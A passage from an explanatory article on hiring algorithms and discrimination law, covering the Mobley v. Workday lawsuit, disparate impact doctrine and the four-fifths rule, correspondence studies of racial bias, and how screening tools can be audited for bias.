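# Hiring algorithms and discrimination: the evidence on screening tools and the difficulty of proving bias

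## How employers screen applicants and what the law calls discrimination

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks, filters or recommends job applicants. Employers use these tools because one vacancy can draw more applications than recruiters have time to read. The simplest tools only search for required words, while the newest use artificial intelligence to interpret a whole résumé. Researchers and lawyers disagree about whether discrimination is more or less common with these tools than with the human recruiters they replace or advise, and about whether the tools make it easier or harder to prove.

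Derek Mobley's case shows how little a rejected applicant may know. Mobley alleges that he applied for a customer service job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He is Black and over forty, and he has anxiety and depression. He says he has sent more than 100 applications since 2017 to companies that use software from Workday, a large vendor of personnel systems, and that all of them failed. One was to Hewlett Packard, for a post whose requirements mirrored those of the contract job he was already doing there.

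Mobley could only guess whether a person or a program had rejected him, and why. The judge had little more evidence, but she found it plausible that software had made the decision because rejections had arrived in the middle of the night. Workday denied Mobley's allegations in August 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### Screening tools at each stage of hiring

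An employer typically advertises a job, collects applications, cuts them to a shortlist, tests or interviews the remaining applicants, and makes an offer. Software can help at every stage, including writing the advertisement and scheduling interviews. Most of the dispute is about shortlisting, because applicants rejected at that stage never meet anyone who might have judged them differently.

The keyword filter is the simplest tool. An employer writes a rule, such as requiring a nursing licence, and the program rejects every application that does not mention one. Anyone with access to the rule can read it and see why an applicant failed. However, a qualified person who words a résumé differently may also fail.

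Scored tests measure reasoning, personality or knowledge of the job, and the employer usually sets a pass mark. Such tests are much older than the software that now delivers them. Several of the jobs Mobley sought required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleges that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on these tests.

A trained model's scoring rule comes from records of past employees rather than from a person writing it by hand. A program finds which features in those records went with some measure of success, such as high sales, and scores new applicants accordingly. The scores therefore depend heavily on which past employees the records cover. Mobley alleges that one Workday product learned only from people already working at each company, and so favoured applicants who resembled them. Workday's lawyers described that product as a bridge to other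 companies' AI features.

In an automated interview, the applicant answers set questions on camera or in a chat window, and software scores the answers. Some employers now use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to read résumés. These models learn from large amounts of text. The employer supplies a job description, a résumé and an instruction, and the model returns a score, a ranking or a summary. The employer doesn't need records of its own past staff, so small firms can use this method too.

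A tool's power depends on how the employer uses its output, and the parties to a lawsuit may disagree about how to describe the tool's role. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) includes Workday's description of its Candidate Skills Match feature. The feature extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also return "pending" or "unable to score". Employers can switch it on or off. Workday maintains that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. The judge was unpersuaded, and noted that Mobley's theory required only that the software take part in the decision, even if it could not reject anyone by itself.

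Scores of this kind can also be unstable. In July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources*, an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms. It found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI, even those lacking obvious information, scored higher than human-written ones. Two products cannot represent the whole market, but the findings show that an applicant's score may partly reflect chance.

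SHRM (2026), an American association of human-resources professionals, reported that 27 per cent of organisations use AI in recruiting, more than in any other part of HR. The survey drew on more than 1,900 HR professionals, according to *The State of AI in HR in 2026* (House, 2026). The 27 per cent includes employers who use AI only to write job postings or schedule interviews, so the share that screens applicants with AI must be lower, but it leaves out plain keyword filters and conventional tests. The figure also counts organisations rather than applicants. SHRM put AI adoption at 60 per cent among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, and since large employers receive more applications, an applicant's chance of encountering such a tool is probably higher than the 27 per cent figure suggests.

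### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability. Lawyers call people who share one of these traits a protected group, and the law gives them two ways to bring a claim.

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, and it normally requires proof of motive. A recruiter who discards applications from women commits it, and so does an employer who instructs a program to do the same. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a practice harms a group is not enough to establish intent.

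His other claims survived and rest on disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice excludes a protected group at a higher rate and the needs of the job do not justify it. The Supreme Court established this theory in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, would not give workers certain jobs unless they had finished high school or passed a standardised intelligence test. Both requirements applied to everyone, but the Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34 per cent of white men in the state had completed high school, against 12 per cent of Black men. It also noted that employees who had met neither requirement were doing those jobs satisfactorily.

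The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work well. It held that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) quotes that passage. It was written by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the federal government, but the office regards the ruling as controversial and wants to narrow it.

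For two decades, the theory of disparate impact rested on the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. In 1989, the Court made such cases harder to win. Under Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio, an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the worker then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed that part of the decision and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A case now has three steps. As an example, suppose a résumé-scoring program deducts points for gaps in employment, and fewer women than men reach the pass mark.

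1. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. It is not enough that the employer has few women on its staff. The plaintiff has to connect the shortfall to the scoring, and if possible to the deduction for gaps. Where the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the Act lets a court treat the whole process as one practice, a provision that could matter for a program whose ingredients nobody can pull apart.
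2. The employer must then show business necessity, which means that the practice is related to the job and needed for it. Here the employer might offer evidence that people with long gaps perform worse in this job. The burden of persuasion is now the employer's.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative: another practice that serves the employer as well, excludes fewer women, and that the employer refuses to adopt. A version of the program that ignores gaps for childcare and predicts performance equally well would be a candidate.

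The Act does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so much depends on how strictly a court reads those terms. Employers have an easier defense in age cases, because the age statute allows a practice based on a reasonable factor other than age. The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims since 2025, but workers can still bring them. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on them does not bind the courts, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* points out.

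### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure of a disparity is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screen, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. For the high-school requirement in Griggs, the census figures give 0.12 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.35.

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 contains no such threshold, and courts have never treated 0.8 as a line between lawful and unlawful hiring. The EEOC now plans to rescind its interpretive parts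 of the Guidelines, with a projected effective date of January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The ratio ignores the number of applicants, which is one reason to treat it with caution. The last column below gives the chance of a gap at least as large, in either direction, if the employer had passed the same number of applicants at random.

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Odds of such a gap by lot |
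|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | Less than 1 in 100 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | About 2 in 3 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Less than 1 in a billion |

If 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men pass a screen, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.67. That ratio is almost worthless as evidence, because it would have been exactly 1 if one more woman and one fewer man had passed. If 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men pass, the ratio is 0.90, which comfortably satisfies the four-fifths rule even though chance cannot plausibly explain the gap of 500. The Guidelines allow for both situations, and lawyers generally pair the ratio with a test of statistical significance.

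The ratio can also look reassuring when a screen passes nearly everyone. If 99 of 100 men and 95 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.96, yet women fail five times as often as men. Small gaps compound across stages. A group with a ratio of 0.85 at each of three stages ends with a ratio of 0.61 (0.85³), even though no stage breaches the rule. An employer cannot always rely on a good final ratio, either. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), Black candidates had failed a state agency's written test more often than white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the agency could not defend the test by pointing to the high share of Black candidates it eventually promoted.

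The ratio does not show why the gap exists. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, list several possible sources: the scoring rule, the outcome the rule aims to predict, the information available to it, or average differences between groups that arose earlier, for instance through unequal schooling. A low ratio is a reason to investigate these sources, but it cannot settle whether the practice is related to the job.

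Proving a disparity also requires other applicants' results, which the employer or vendor has and the applicant does not. Mobley had no group figures, but the court let his claim proceed on his own record. It reasoned that more than 100 rejections across many companies resembled 100 similar applicants all being rejected by one company. At that early stage, the court was deciding only whether the claim was plausible. To win, he would have to prove a disparity across the group.

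### Prejudice and statistical discrimination

Economists distinguish two reasons an employer might treat groups differently. One is prejudice, where the employer dislikes members of a group, or thinks less of them, and would pass over a better applicant to avoid hiring one. The other is statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by a group average. For example, an employer with no hostility towards women might believe that women on average leave a job sooner, and so mark down every woman who applies, including those who would have stayed.

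American law generally forbids both, even when the average is accurate. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), an employer required women to pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that difference but still found discrimination, because many individual women would not live as long as the average man. The law allows narrow exceptions, such as for a job that only a person of one sex can do.

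The distinction matters for software because a trained model predicts how one applicant will perform from how other people with similar features performed. The law generally allows this; an employer may prefer experienced applicants because experienced people tend to do better. But a program that marks applicants down for their sex does what the employer in Manhart did. Cases are harder when the program uses a proxy, which is permitted information, such as a postcode, that partly reveals a protected trait. Mobley's résumé listed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and a graduation year of 1995, and the court accepted that software could plausibly infer his race and age from these. If an employer uses such information without intending to discriminate, the applicant will usually have to rely on disparate impact.

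### Three views of the problem

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions, provided that the law requires employers to keep the data and the program for examination. Critics hold that the tools reproduce past discrimination and shield it from the law. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, shares this concern in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* and warns that software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that unequal outcomes are not in themselves discrimination, and that the law should penalise a practice only where its effects indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

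## Why discrimination by human recruiters is hard to prove

Any judgement of screening tools needs a baseline of how often human recruiters discriminate and how often anyone can prove it. Economists and sociologists measure discrimination with correspondence studies, which send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. Dozens of these studies leave little doubt that American employers often treat Black applicants worse than equally qualified white ones, but a rejected applicant can do very little with that evidence in court.

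### Experiments with fictitious applicants

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. The same résumé could therefore carry either kind of name, so only the names could explain a difference in the overall results.

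Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the white-named applicants and 6.45 per cent of the Black-named ones. The callback gap, the difference between two groups' rates of being invited to the next stage, was 3.2 percentage points. White-named applicants received 50 per cent more callbacks, about the same increase as eight extra years of experience would have brought. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names.

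Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged the weaknesses of their method. They measured callbacks rather than jobs or wages. Some recruiters may not have noticed the names, many Black Americans do not have distinctive ones, and newspaper advertisements were only one way to find work. The study also took place in two cities more than twenty years ago.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent enough applications to study individual companies. Between October 2019 and April 2021 they sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American employers. They aimed to find 125 vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and to send eight applications per vacancy. Within 30 days the companies had contacted 25.1 per cent of the white-named applicants and 23.0 per cent of the Black-named ones. After adjusting for the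 applicants' other characteristics, the researchers found a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the Black contact rate.

An average like that could come from mild bias everywhere or from severe bias in a few places. Kline and colleagues found that most companies seemed to favour white names slightly, and a few favoured them heavily. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers flagged 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical method that limited the expected number of mistakes to about one. Averages can also hide discrimination completely. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

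The applications went through online portals, and software may have screened some of them before a recruiter saw them, so these figures do not isolate human judgement. The gaps varied little between the outside vendors that ran the portals, which Kline and colleagues take as evidence that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies. Still, the 2.1-point gap measures the companies' whole response, including any screening by software. Bertrand and Mullainathan mostly faxed their résumés, so they probably came closer to testing people alone. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) has since used paired résumés to test language models alone.

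In a later paper, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) named the companies and graded 97 of them on their treatment of Black applicants. Two car businesses, Genuine Parts (which trades as Napa) and AutoNation, received the worst grade, with an estimated average gap of 24 per cent. The gap was 3 per cent for the 14 companies with the best grade. Most companies received middle grades, partly because the estimates were too noisy to separate them. According to Michigan Public (2024), Genuine Parts responded that it was always evaluating its practices to ensure inclusivity, and AutoNation did not reply to a request for comment.

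Callback gaps also vary with the kind of job. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, analysed 36,880 applications they had sent in 2016 and 2017 in the names of new graduates. In management jobs, Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's, compared with 1.7 points in office and administrative jobs. Gaps were widest in work that called for analysis and dealing with people, skills that a recruiter has to judge largely by impression. They were narrower in routine work, where a test or certificate can show more of an applicant's ability.

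Management and clerical jobs differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show that the recruiter's discretion causes the gap. But Braun and colleagues also randomly gave some applicants extra credentials, such as programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs with more structured screening, two of these credentials each narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points, enough to close it, although the estimates are imprecise. The same credentials did not narrow the gap in jobs that left more to judgement.

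There is little sign that the problem is fading. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* (2017), by Pager, Lincoln Quillian and others, pooled 24 American experiments conducted since 1989. White applicants received on average 36 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants and 24 per cent more than Latinos. The gap for Black applicants had not changed in 25 years, though there was modest evidence of a decline for Latinos. According to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023), Quillian later compared six countries, using studies from 1969 to 2019, and found a significant decline in discrimination only in France, where it had started very high.

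The evidence on sex is more mixed. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American studies with 243,202 applications and found no significant overall gap between men and women. But in occupations where most workers are women, white women received more callbacks than white men, while Black women had no such advantage over Black men.

### From a pattern to a single decision

A plaintiff in an American civil case generally has to show that discrimination more likely than not occurred. Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures are far from enough to show this for any one applicant. Of 1,000 applications under Black names, about 935 got no callback, and about 903 would have got none under white names. The name therefore accounts, on balance, for roughly 32 of the 935 failures, or 3 in 100. The other applicants would have heard nothing under either name, and no one can tell from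 a rejection which group an applicant is in.

The results for each advertisement also make it hard to tell which employers discriminated. For 83 per cent of the advertisements, employers called nobody back. Among the rest, 111 employers favoured the white-named applicants and 46 favoured the Black-named ones. Without discrimination the two numbers should have been about equal, so some of the 111 almost certainly discriminated. But each employer received four different résumés, and an employer who called only one applicant may have preferred that person's experience.

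Kline and colleagues reduced this problem by sending up to 1,000 applications to a single company. But they say it is unclear whether such evidence would be enough on its own to win a claim of disparate treatment, and they stress that their grades are not a legal finding. A court might hesitate to rely on grades that take account of each company's industry, because a judge could hardly hold one company liable for what its competitors did. Disney's own results, for example, slightly favoured Black applicants, with a wide margin of error. The industry adjustment, which makes the grades more accurate on average, moved Disney to the worst grade because most of its jobs in the sample were in shops, and other retailers of that kind had large racial gaps.

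A court therefore has to examine the particular decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, call this "enormously difficult" when people make the decisions. They had explained why at length a year earlier. One reason is that people lie. Recruiters who discriminate rarely write it down and have good reason to deny it when a lawyer asks.

Another reason is that people often do not know why they made a choice. Kleinberg and colleagues draw on a review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), and on related experiments. In one, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were nearby. When asked in every way the researchers could think of why they had not helped, the participants kept insisting that the presence of other people had made no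 difference. These participants were bystanders rather than recruiters, and psychologists still dispute how far unconscious racial bias affects behaviour outside the laboratory. Even so, an honest recruiter may give a court a wrong account of a decision, which makes discrimination harder to prove.

A recruiter's bias can alter the evidence by making applicants perform worse in interviews. In a 1974 experiment, white Princeton students who interviewed Black and white applicants sat further from the Black applicants and gave them less time. The researchers then trained interviewers to treat new applicants in one of these two ways. Observers rated the applicants who got the colder treatment as performing worse. A recruiter could therefore report truthfully that a Black applicant had interviewed badly without realising that the recruiter's own manner was part of the cause.

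Discrimination in a single past decision is hard to prove because nobody can rerun the decision with one fact about the applicant changed. Correspondence studies do something close to this, but only across large numbers of employers. A recruiter cannot forget an applicant and read the same résumé afresh under another name, and asking what the recruiter would have done only produces another self-report.

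Lawyers can instead look for similar applicants whom the employer treated differently. Kleinberg and colleagues explain why this often fails. In their example, a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years, and twenty qualifications might plausibly matter. Even if each qualification is a yes or no, twenty of them allow more than a million combinations, so a rejected woman is unlikely to match any of the ten people hired. Her lawyer could compare fewer qualifications and find a hired man who matches her on those, but the employer can then reply that one of the omitted qualifications decided the matter. To rebut that, she would need to show which qualifications predict good work, and employers often have no agreed measure of it, even for a job such as shop cashier.

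### The legal workarounds

Courts have long recognised that employers rarely admit to discriminating. The standard method for proving a motive indirectly comes from McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, was laid off by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas and then joined protests against its treatment of Black workers, including one that blocked roads to its plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied and was rejected, with the company citing the roadblock.

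The Supreme Court ruled that an applicant in Green's position can begin by showing four fairly simple things: that he belongs to a protected group, that he was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection and some evidence for it, but does not have to prove that it was the real reason. The applicant then has to persuade the court that the reason is a pretext.

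Most of the difficulty lies in that last step. The Court suggested that Green might show that the company had kept white workers who had done comparable things. Green, who eventually lost, had worked there and might have known of some, but an outside applicant usually has no idea who else applied or why they succeeded. If a recruiter says that another candidate seemed a better fit, there may be nothing definite to disprove. Even disproving the reason may not be enough, because the Court held in St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks (1993) that a judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to.

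A disparate impact claim does not require proof of motive. Until the late 1980s, the Supreme Court had applied disparate impact only to fixed requirements, such as the diploma and the intelligence test in Griggs. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, had sought promotion four times, and each time white supervisors chose a white candidate. The bank had no written criteria and left the decision to the supervisors. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), the Court held that such subjective judgement can also have a disparate impact. It reasoned that an employer could otherwise avoid liability under Griggs by combining its tests with a supervisor's opinion.

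A year later, the Court's decision in Wards Cove made it much harder for workers to rely on Watson. Workers at Alaskan salmon canneries complained that non-white employees filled most of the unskilled cannery jobs while white employees held most of the better-paid ones. They blamed several practices, including favouritism towards relatives and a lack of objective hiring criteria. The Court said this comparison proved little because it ignored who was qualified for the better jobs. The Court also required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity.

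Congress kept that demand in the 1991 Act but made an exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated. A recruiter's overall impression of a résumé seems likely to qualify. But the applicant must still show that the process as a whole selected one group at a lower rate, and a firm that has made ten hires will seldom have enough data to show this.

Workers could get a larger sample by suing together. About 1.5 million women were potential members of the class in Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes (2011), which concerned pay and promotion rather than hiring. Women held about 70 per cent of the hourly jobs in Wal-Mart's stores but only a third of the management jobs. The plaintiffs argued that the company gave local managers wide discretion and that the managers used it to favour men.

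Five of the nine justices held that the women had too little in common to sue as one class. Thousands of managers had each made their own decisions, and the majority saw no single company practice that a court could judge for all the women. The plaintiffs' expert, a sociologist, had testified that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes had affected 0.5 per cent or 95 per cent of decisions. The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated, and smaller groups of women could still sue. But the ruling makes it harder to bring a joint claim against a company that relies on discretion, yet Braun and colleagues found the largest callback gaps in the jobs that leave most to discretion.

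In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), a death-penalty case, the Supreme Court showed the same reluctance outside employment law. Warren McCleskey, a Black man convicted in Georgia of killing a white police officer, relied on a study showing that the state's courts imposed death sentences more often when the victim was white. The Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld his sentence because he had not proved that anyone had discriminated in his own case. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the case as the central example of how a statistical pattern can fall short of proving that an individual was wronged. However, the Court noted that it had accepted statistics as proof of intent in job cases, where fewer people make the decisions and the employer has a chance to explain them.

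### How often applicants sue

Rejected applicants complain far less often than workers who have lost their jobs. John Donohue and Peter Siegelman's *The Changing Nature of Employment Discrimination Litigation* (1991) found that in 1966, EEOC charges about hiring outnumbered those about firing by about 50 per cent. By 1985, firing charges outnumbered hiring charges by more than six to one.

Difficulty of proof only partly explains why more discrimination claims concern firing than hiring. As employers hired more women and Black workers, more of them had jobs to lose, and a person who loses an established job often has more at stake than an applicant who can try elsewhere. But discrimination is also easier for a fired worker to prove, because they know the manager, the colleagues who stayed and the contents of past appraisals, while an applicant typically has only a rejection email.

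People who do sue over discrimination at work usually lose if a court decides the case. In *Employment Discrimination Plaintiffs in Federal Court*, Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab (2009) found that plaintiffs won 15 per cent of such cases between 1979 and 2006, compared with 51 per cent of other civil cases. Their figures leave out settlements, which may include many of the strongest claims, and do not separate hiring from firing. Together, the two studies show that hiring claims are rare and that job discrimination claims in general are hard to win, but they do not show that applicants who get to court do worse than fired employees.

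### The case for statistical proof

This account may be too pessimistic about the courts. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges regularly use statistics to reconstruct how an employer made its decisions. Kline and colleagues cite two 1977 Supreme Court rulings. In Teamsters v. United States, the Court held that a judge can infer a discriminatory motive from differences in treatment. Once the government has proved a pattern of discrimination, the judge may presume that each decision made while the pattern lasted was part of it, and the company has to show otherwise. In Hazelwood School District v. United States, the Court held that a large enough statistical disparity alone can sometimes establish a preliminary case of intentional discrimination.

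The EEOC can also bring a case on behalf of many workers without meeting the class-action requirements that the women in Dukes failed to meet. But it does not often start a Title VII investigation on its own initiative. Its commissioners filed an average of 13 charges a year in fiscal years 2016 to 2019.

Statistical proof is strongest against employers that hire in large numbers. The EEOC's compliance manual describes a company where Black people make up 20 per cent of applicants for manufacturing jobs, but none of the 87 people it hires in six years is Black. If every applicant were equally likely to be hired, the chance of that result would be about 4 in a billion (0.8⁸⁷), and a court would expect a very good explanation. If a firm hired only ten people from the same pool, the chance of none being Black would be about 1 in 9.

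## The view that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that software can make discrimination easier to prove, because an expert can rerun a program's decision as often as necessary and does not have to rely on the few people a firm has hired. They write that proof will be easier when an algorithm is involved, "or at least it should be, and can be made to be". The qualification refers to record-keeping laws, which their argument depends on.

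Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms can be biased, because people choose the data and the goal and can build old prejudices into either. A biased tool may reject as many women as a biased recruiter would, but an expert can test the tool's data and program, while a recruiter can only recall how they decided. Whether tools also make better choices is a separate question, though some of the same researchers found that they did for bail decisions in New York.

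### How an employer builds a screening tool

The argument is about tools that learn from past data. Each tool involves two programs, which people often confuse. The trainer learns from the data and produces the screener, a scoring rule that the employer applies to new applicants. Applicants encounter only the screener, but most of the choices that can make it discriminate come earlier, when someone sets up the trainer.

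Kleinberg and colleagues divide the work into five steps:

1. The builder collects records of past workers. The result resembles a spreadsheet, with a row for each worker and columns for the contents of the application and the person's later performance.
2. The builder chooses an outcome to predict. A manager can look for "good workers", but a program needs something measurable. A police force that chooses arrests will favour applicants likely to make many arrests over those likely to get on well with local residents.
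3. The builder chooses the candidate predictors, which are the facts about each applicant that the trainer may use.
4. The trainer finds the combination of predictors that best predicts the outcome in the records. That combination is the screener.
5. The builder tests the screener on records held back from training. A rule can fit the quirks of the data that produced it, so only unseen records show whether it works for new people.

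The training algorithm usually works out from the data how much each fact about an applicant should count, though many people assume that a programmer decides this. If left-handed police officers have performed as well as right-handed ones, the algorithm will give handedness no weight. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore regard the resulting screening algorithm as a mechanical product of earlier human choices that cannot add bias of its own.

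That holds only if the builder follows the normal procedure. A dishonest builder could add a line of code that lowers every woman's score, or train the screener so carelessly that it predicts badly for some groups. But an outside expert who has the same data, outcome and available predictor variables can train a new screener. If the expert's version predicts much better than the firm's, the firm will have to explain why.

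### Testing a tool with altered applications

With access to the screener, a rejected woman's lawyers can resubmit her application with one fact changed. They can see whether she would have passed the screen if she were a man, had two more years of experience, or had no gap in her employment. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual query. A recruiter could only guess how they would have judged the altered application, but a fixed screener gives it the same score it would have given originally.

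The same access helps when a firm has hired few people, because its screener can still score many thousands of invented applicants. An expert can vary twenty qualifications, one at a time or in combination, and see which ones change the score.

None of this requires anyone to read the code. Kleinberg and colleagues go further and say it is mathematically impossible to tell from code what an algorithm will do. No general method can predict every program's behaviour from its text, but some programs, such as a short keyword filter, are easy to read. A trained model may consist of thousands of numerical weights that mean little to a reader, so an expert learns more by running it.

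Experts can test the trainer in a similar way, for example by inventing records in which Black workers outperform white ones and running the trainer on them. The resulting screener should favour Black applicants. If it still ranks white applicants far higher, someone has probably hidden something in the trainer.

Counterfactual queries can miss discrimination because they change only what the questioner thinks to change. If an expert replaced the name on Derek Mobley's résumé but left his degree from Morehouse College, the score might stay the same because the degree still suggests that he is Black. A tool that never receives an applicant's race can still rely on proxies, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. Queries about one applicant are therefore best at catching a tool that uses race or sex directly. To explain why a tool passes fewer women than men, an expert has to compare whole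 groups and examine the choices made in designing the trainer.

### Tracing a gap to its source

The outcome a tool is trained to predict is often the most important of those choices. If an employer trains a tool to predict whom its managers would hire, the tool will reproduce the managers' preferences. Even an apparently objective outcome can favour one group. A data-entry firm that measures its staff by hours at work, rather than by the work they complete, may give lower ratings to women who have more to do at home.

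An employer can cause a gap by leaving out candidate predictors. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that collects rankings for four-year colleges but not for two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates. Another firm might record which high school each applicant attended but not how well they did there, so its tool could not recognise an excellent student from a poor school.

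Training an algorithm includes choosing which past workers it learns from. If the records come from a workplace that was hostile to women, the women in them may have performed worse because of that hostility, and the training algorithm will treat the difference as if it were true of women in general.

Past discrimination can push a tool against the group that suffered it or in that group's favour, because employers know how people performed only if they hired them. This is the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only women who interviewed badly. The women in his records will tend to underperform, and a tool trained on those records will underrate women. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, give an opposite example. If judges release Black defendants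 only when the risk is especially low, the Black defendants they release will turn up for trial more reliably than the white ones. An algorithm trained on those records will rate Black defendants more favourably than the judges did. An investigator therefore has to find out how the records were produced, and cannot assume that a tool has the same bias as the people whose decisions it was trained on.

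In the appendix to their article, Kleinberg and colleagues express the sources of a gap as an equation. The symbol Δ stands for the average in the advantaged group minus the average in the disadvantaged group:

Δ(t∘r) = Δ(f) + [Δ(g) − Δ(f)] + [Δ(h∘r) − Δ(g)] + [Δ(t∘r) − Δ(h∘r)]

In this equation, f is an applicant's true productivity, g is the outcome the builder chose to stand for it, and r is the limited information the builder has about each applicant. The best possible estimate of g from that information is h∘r, while t∘r is the score the trainer actually produces. The terms on the right cancel to leave Δ(t∘r), so the equation always holds. It is useful because each bracket isolates the effect of one choice, first of the outcome, then of the predictors, then of the training procedure. The remaining term, Δ(f), is a difference in productivity that arose before anyone applied.

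In a hypothetical case, a retailer's tool scores applicants for sales jobs from 0 to 100, and men score 12 points higher than women on average. The retailer trained the tool on data from one branch, whose manager gave women fewer shifts. The application form asked only about full-time sales experience, and the tool was trained to predict hours worked in the first year. An expert could correct the choice of branch, the form and the predicted outcome one at a time, keeping each correction in place and retraining the tool after each.

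| Version of the tool | Men's average | Women's average | Gap | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the retailer used it | 70 | 58 | 12 | 0.61 |
| Trained on all branches | 70 | 61 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Part-time experience added | 69 | 64 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Outcome changed to sales per hour | 68 | 66 | 2 | 0.92 |

The last column assumes that the retailer passes the top-scoring half of 100 men and 100 women, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Of the original 12 points, the training data account for 3, the missing predictor for 4 and the outcome for 3. The last 2 points might exist because fewer of the women had been offered sales training in earlier jobs, a difference that redesigning the tool would not remove.

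This breakdown would help a plaintiff at each step of a disparate impact case. It identifies particular practices that cause the disparity, and the retrained versions could serve as less discriminatory alternatives. The expert can also measure how much the employer would lose from each correction. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an estate agency whose tool predicts first-year sales and disadvantages women. If predicting sales over two years removes the disparity and hardly affects the agency's total sales, the agency will struggle to defend its original choice. If an employer claims that it chose an outcome because it values that outcome most, its own promotions and appraisals can also be evidence against the claim.

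In a real case, nobody observes true productivity, so an expert can only replace one imperfect measure with a better one. The order of the corrections also matters. If the expert had changed the outcome first, the gap might have fallen by 5 points rather than 3, so each side in a lawsuit could choose the order that suited it.

### The hospital risk score

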